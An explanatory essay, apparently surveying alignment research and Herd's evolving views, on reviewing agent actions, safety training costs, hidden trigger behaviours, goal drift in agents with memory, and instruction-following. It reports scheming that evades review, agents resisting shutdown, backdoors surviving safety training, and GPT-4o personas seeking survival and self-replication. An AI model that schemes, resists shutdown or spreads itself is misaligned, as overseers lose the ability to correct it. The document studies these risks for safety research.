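Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89% of the same ones. These results allow a rough check of whether the testers' mistakes were independent of auto mode's. If they had been, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught six. It seems that even a person and a model can find the same cases hard. Combining both checks would have raised the total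 stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

This supports Herd's prediction that developers will adopt a cheap review voluntarily. It also supports his reason, because Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, which customers care about anyway. But the companies' reviewers mostly judge single actions, whereas Herd wanted several copies of the model to consider a whole plan. People may also be more useful for reviewing whole plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of individual requests. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions, and this is the case where Herd most needs review to work.

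### When every reviewer is the same model

Herd pictured a language model agent as a committee whose members keep changing, which would make it hard for them to work together against the committee's stated goals. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that committees have a different problem, because members leave safety to someone else.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so they had to choose what to sacrifice. A single agent running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points higher than a team of nine running the same model. For two older models, the gap was five points or less.

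Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to check for system-wide failures and more likely to explain away or ignore the ones they found. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a safety specification first.

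The experiment gives only limited reason to doubt Herd's reviewers, because they would see the complete plan and have only one job, while the reviewers in the experiment checked parts of a program during its construction. The remedy that worked also resembles the other half of Herd's proposal, since it begins with a written statement of what the system must achieve. This evidence suggests that plain-language goals help if some agent is responsible for enforcing them.

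### Teaching the principles in training

Developers have also moved plain-language goals from the prompt into training. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI describes showing a model its written safety rules and collecting answers that reason about them. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on those answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules by itself. Next, during reinforcement learning, a second model that is given the rules scores the first model's answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 model became better at refusing harmful requests and at accepting harmless ones.

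In early 2025 Herd described this as an example of what he called System 2 alignment, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. He argued that developers will make agents more capable by building ways for them to deliberate, check their decisions and manage their thinking, and can then use the same methods for alignment with little extra effort. He found OpenAI's tests fairly compelling, but thought they showed control over a chatbot's behavior rather than alignment of an agent with its own goals.

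The method can also leave old behavior in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used larger reasoning models to teach smaller ones, and traced the remaining unsafe answers to the small models' original training. A small model that gave an unsafe answer often gave safe ones on other attempts. Generating eight answers and picking the one least like the original model's answers cut successful attacks by roughly 30% on average. By Leike's way of counting, though, generating eight answers instead of one is a 700% performance tax.

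Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of good behavior worked better when the examples included the reasons for it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their fictional dilemmas. Training it on thousands of similar cases in which an AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%, but when the AI in those cases also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of such cases, it fell to about 1%. The team got the same result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own dilemmas.

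A model can also score well on a test without behaving better elsewhere. Training on cases much like the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not in separate automated audits. The benefits of training on the advice conversations carried over better, and the model trained on them did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehavior. But the team used older models and a limited set of tests, so a developer can't yet assume that a model has learned a principle well enough to make review unnecessary.

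### The measured cost of safety training

Safety training also has a tax, which researchers have measured more often than the tax of review. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on one safety dataset reduced its average reasoning accuracy by 7.09%. A dataset of plain refusals made the model safer but reduced accuracy by 30.91%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) links much of this loss to training a model on text unlike its own. Rewriting the plain refusals to suit the model improved average accuracy by 30.2% compared with training on the originals, and rewriting a different safety dataset, R1-ACT, improved it by 21.2%. Other methods seem to have a low tax from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding text about well-behaved AI to a model's early training only marginally affected its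 general abilities.

The tax on a larger model may be smaller. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites earlier work in which training on human feedback reduced the abilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved those of larger ones. Canale also measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed level of safety grows with a model's size, N:

effort = a × N^α

If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than model size. For correcting risky attitudes that open models expressed, α was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times the effort. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether α is below 1.

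Canale also planted a hidden behavior that appeared only in response to a trigger. Training removed the behavior quickly when the trigger was known, but when it wasn't, the behavior survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, but the results suggest that a low tax on correcting visible faults is weak evidence that the tax on correcting hidden ones is also low.

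### Herd's view in 2026

In June 2026 Herd judged that his early work on agents had been largely wrong about the speed and order of progress. In 2023 he had given language model agents about a 40% chance of becoming AGI soon, most likely within two to six years. He expected developers to reach AGI by surrounding a model with prompts and memory systems, as in AutoGPT, an early agent. Those systems didn't quickly become useful, and progress came more from training models to reason at length, which he had also predicted would be important.

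Herd now thinks there is a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI able to take over will be an enhanced language model. He expects developers to align it mainly by training, much as they align today's models, with review as a modest addition. He admits that prompting a model with its goals sounds "laughably weak", but notes that coding agents already keep lists of goals and remind the model of them at intervals.

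Herd still finds review promising and expects developers to use it as they approach AGI, though he thinks a highly intelligent model could probably defeat it. He hopes review can help keep slightly superhuman systems safe enough to work on alignment research. In 2023, he saw little point in using AI for alignment research when a reader of his post suggested it.

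## Whether the alignment lasts as the agent keeps learning

In his November 2023 post, Herd left open whether his plans' loose initial alignment would survive continual learning, which is learning that continues after a system is deployed. He had described the problem earlier that year in *The alignment stability problem*. In a May 2023 comment on *value drift threat models*, he named Byrnes's plan and his own among several promising approaches and said none of them really addressed the problem.

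Language models at the time didn't learn after release, and Herd thought this explained some of the optimism about aligning them. He expected developers to build models that keep learning.

### A goal that changes while its wording stays the same

Suppose an agent's main goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people. During some task, it concludes that certain animals and AIs are people, and saves this conclusion to memory. The wording of its goal is the same, but the goal now requires different actions. The agent might refuse to book a pest controller, or object when its owner deletes an old AI system.

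The example of "people" comes from Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), where he compares such changes to a child becoming a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from. Most of what an agent learns, such as which folder the reports go in, just helps it do the same job better. But Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate learning that changes goals from learning that makes an agent useful, and in both cases the agent draws a conclusion and remembers it.

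The plans define the agent's goal by the agent's own concepts. This keeps the alignment tax low, but it also means that an agent that revises one of those concepts revises its goal. Byrnes's worry about continuous learning is the same problem in an agent with an edited critic.

### One goal or many

An intelligent agent has a reason to keep its goals. An agent that wants diamonds would make fewer of them if it came to want stamps instead, so it should try to prevent that change. A goal is reflectively stable if the agent would choose to keep it after thinking it over.

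The alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed training an agent to value diamonds by linking them to reward in many kinds of task. His argument convinced Herd that a single, well-defined goal would be stable if it dominated the others. But Herd didn't think this settled whether an agent with several goals would stay aligned, since Turner concluded only that the strongest goal should survive.

An agent might value both honesty and sparing people pain. It can't always do both, so once it realizes these values will keep conflicting, it has a reason to rank them, and the lower-ranked one may not last. Developers can't tell from Turner's argument which value will prevail. Herd thought an agent with many goals might even end up with only one.

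A dominant goal could also drift slowly, which Herd thought Turner's argument didn't address. An agent can resist changes to its goal when it recognizes them, but it will see a new understanding of "people" as a discovery.

Herd looked to humans for evidence, since they have many goals and seem fairly stable. People who lose their religion mostly go on wanting to help others. But human lives are short, and people may stay kind only because their brains keep rewarding them for it. One commenter on *The alignment stability problem* thought sleeping five hours instead of eight could stop someone from wanting to help. Herd agreed and mentioned a friend who got divorced after treatment for sleep apnea. Both spouses had been sad and angry when they married, and the friend no longer was.

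### Getting AI to do the remaining research

The reader's proposal to automate alignment research might get around the problem. If loosely aligned systems of about human level can do the research quickly, the first alignment only has to last until they find a better one. Herd replied that there was little point in using such agents to align some other type of AI. Herd overlooked stability here, because the system most in need of further alignment might be the same agent after a year of learning. By September 2024, Herd doubted that anyone would solve stability for agents with many goals without superintelligent help.

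The plan needs AI that can solve very hard problems without being too dangerous to use. Under one of Herd's short posts, a commenter doubted that developers could stop at that level of capability. They compared solving these problems to inventing language when nobody has one, and asked why the process that produced such an AI wouldn't immediately produce a much smarter one.

People must also be able to judge whether the research is good. In a discussion that Herd joined, one commenter argued that checking work is generally much easier than doing it, as with mathematical proofs. Another agreed, but thought the main difficulty was turning the informal idea of alignment into a precise specification, without which the work can't be checked exactly.

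Herd shares Wentworth's related worry that models might produce an elaborate but sloppy plan for aligning their successors and convince people that it will work. He hopes developers can reduce this risk by making models better at noticing their own uncertainty and mistakes.

### Keeping people able to correct it

In May 2024, Herd proposed his own solution in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. An AGI's central goal would be to do what its principals (the people it answers to) tell it, as they mean it, and to check with them before doing anything important. He later gave the example of an AGI looking for a cure for cancer. It reports that engineering a gene drive to painlessly eliminate humanity should work. The user explains that they wanted the humans to survive, and the AGI looks for another approach.

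This AGI needs to understand roughly what one person wants right now, and to ask, but it doesn't need an accurate theory of human values. If its goals start to drift, its principals can notice and correct them. In September 2024, Herd added a note to *The alignment stability problem* claiming that this solves the problem, though it leaves competing humans in charge of AGIs that can improve themselves.

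But it solves the problem only if the agent also stays willing to accept correction. Its principals can tell it that it's wrong if it changes its mind about who counts as a person, but it may not listen if it changes its mind about who counts as a principal.

Another commenter thought instruction-following might have a higher alignment tax. Herd asked whether the tax wouldn't be lower, since instruction-following is easier to build. The commenter replied that the tax also includes lost ability. One instruction captures only a small part of what people value, so it isn't safe to let the AI pursue it too hard. Checking also takes the principals' time, and they will have more to check as the agent does more work.

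In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd described several difficulties of his own. One is that an agent devoted to its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. It can't fetch your coffee if you switch it off or send it for tea. Herd's best fix was to make the agent care more about following the next instruction than the current one. But then it would still resist shutdown, because an agent that is off can't follow any instructions. He therefore suggested ranking its goals:

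1. Shut down if told to.
2. Stay open to new instructions.
3. Carry out the current instruction.

He admitted that this felt like a clumsy hack, but current models handle ranked goals fairly well and he thought developers might try it.

The agent also has to recognize its principals and know what to do if they disagree or die. Herd was more worried about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Training that emphasizes following instructions could make a model more likely to follow a stranger's instructions too.

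Developers are also unlikely to train for instruction-following alone, since they want models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Herd thought an agent trained only to follow instructions would probably keep that goal when it reflected on it, but he couldn't predict what an agent with a mixture of goals would do. So in practice, instruction-following probably has the problem of many goals that it was supposed to avoid.

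A commenter on the 2025 post thought some mixture of good values and instruction-following was unavoidable. As people ask AI to do more complicated things, developers can't list every request that might hurt somebody else, so the model will need good values to weigh the harm itself. Herd conceded that developers might combine the two, and that the values might come to dominate, by accident or on purpose. In June 2026 he thought Anthropic seemed undecided. Its new constitution for Claude aims mainly at good values, but also gives weak priority to staying under human control.

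### Who gives the instructions

If instruction-following works perfectly, much depends on who gives the instructions. In the discussion of *The alignment stability problem*, a commenter objected that humans aren't aligned either, citing Stalin. Herd guessed that most people would become kinder if they had nearly unlimited power and nothing to fear, but he wasn't sure.

He also worried about many people controlling many AGIs, because he expected the balance of power to favor whoever attacked first. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he saw early government control of AGI, perhaps with an agreement between the US and China, as the only realistic way to prevent this.

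By June 2026, this danger had substantially shifted Herd's hopes back toward an AGI with good values of its own, though he still weakly believed that instruction-following was easier. In August, he published a post on how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people. The title of another post from the same day claims that extreme concentration of power over superintelligence "has non-obvious advantages". With fewer people in control, there would be fewer who might attack first, but the outcome would depend more on each person's character.

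### How Herd became less confident

Herd made his worry about learning more concrete in April 2025, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. He compares a language model to a person with amnesia who knows a lot but can't learn anything new. That person could do simple office work from written instructions but would be maddening to supervise, so companies have a strong reason to give their agents memory. Developers could do this by managing the text the model sees, storing notes for it to retrieve, or training it further on what it has learned. At the time, Herd thought agents were too incompetent to direct their own learning. By June 2026, he thought the notes that coding agents keep were becoming useful.

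Memory can make a rare mistake permanent. Suppose an agent talks itself into a bad goal on one task in 10,000 (an invented figure). Without memory, the mistake affects only that task. If the agent saves its conclusions, the chance that it has adopted a bad goal at some point in 10,000 tasks is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The agent then keeps the bad goal until somebody notices. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) raises a similar worry, that an AI that schemes only occasionally could come to scheme consistently as it updates its memories. It also argues that some plausible countermeasures require reasonably few resources, which would help keep the alignment tax low.

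*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, from September 2025, explains why Herd had become more pessimistic. He imagines "SuperClaude", a kind and capable agent sorting product reviews. To do long tasks well, it has to keep track of what each step is for. It sorts the reviews to judge a product, and it judges the product because a user asked. It might then reason about why it does what users ask. Its training has given it habits but no clear answer. It might decide that its goal is to be helpful in the way its creators intended, or that "following instructions" just means acting on earlier text, which it can write itself.

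Herd had hoped that an agent below human level would see the risk of its goals changing and protect the ones its developers had given it. He now thought it would first want to be sure which goals were really important, which would start the inquiry that worried him.

Herd didn't expect ordinary training to stop an agent from questioning its main goals. An agent that abandons its task gets a bad score, but once it stops doing this in training, training no longer pushes it to improve. It has learned just enough to stay on task in training, and something in real use might push it harder to stray. Developers could deliberately train it not to question its main goals, but they would then be asking it to reason brilliantly about everything except itself. Herd thought independent review and his other System 2 methods might postpone such reasoning but probably wouldn't prevent it forever.

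He tried these questions on Claude Opus 4.1 in one long conversation. The model could follow the arguments and produce many of them itself, though it needed a lot of prodding. More or less unprompted, it suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Herd called the conversation an anecdote and wanted researchers to run proper experiments. In June 2026 he contributed to a series of posts with the Aether research group on how continual learning might affect safety and what researchers could do about it.

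Herd also revised his LessWrong profile. In a copy from December 2025, he wrote that developers can probably align language model agents "even when they're more autonomous and competent than humans". In a copy from September 2026, he wrote that they can probably do it up to about human level, "but then it gets really dicey". In the earlier copy, he also wrote that such an AGI could probably stay aligned even if it became much smarter than people. In the later copy, he changed this to "might" and called his latest thinking "a definite maybe". He put the chance of doom at around 50% in both.

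Herd still thinks something like the initial alignment he described in 2023 is likely, but he is less confident that an aligned agent would stay aligned as it became smarter. The copies don't show when he changed his mind, but he had already published his doubts in September 2025, so the December profile was probably out of date.

### Models whose stated goals changed

When he wrote about SuperClaude, Herd could find no experiments that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals. The closest he found was *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), in which Lucassen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-era models would sensibly move from a subgoal up to the larger goal behind it. They didn't test what a model would conclude about its main goals.

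Herd also pointed to anecdotes about some versions of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which fairly often claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. In March 2025, a LessWrong moderator reported 10 to 20 submissions a day inspired by this or similar behavior. Some of these AI personas asked users to post text that would start copies of them elsewhere. This suggests that a model's stated goals can change unintentionally in ordinary use. But users' questions had prompted the model to think about itself rather than about its goals, and he accepted that role-playing was a large part of this behavior.

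In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd also quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models. In automated tests, about 13% of conversations reached a "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns, even though testers had given the models specific tasks or roles. Herd thought this looked more like wireheading, in which an agent seeks a pleasant state instead of doing its job, than like the models revealing a hidden goal.

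Neither case shows a model reasoning its way to a new goal and keeping it. To test for that, Herd suggested having a second model question and argue with the first about its goals, then measuring whether the first model's stated beliefs and behavior changed. He wanted researchers to try worst cases, because a single failure might be enough to misalign an agent that remembers its conclusions.
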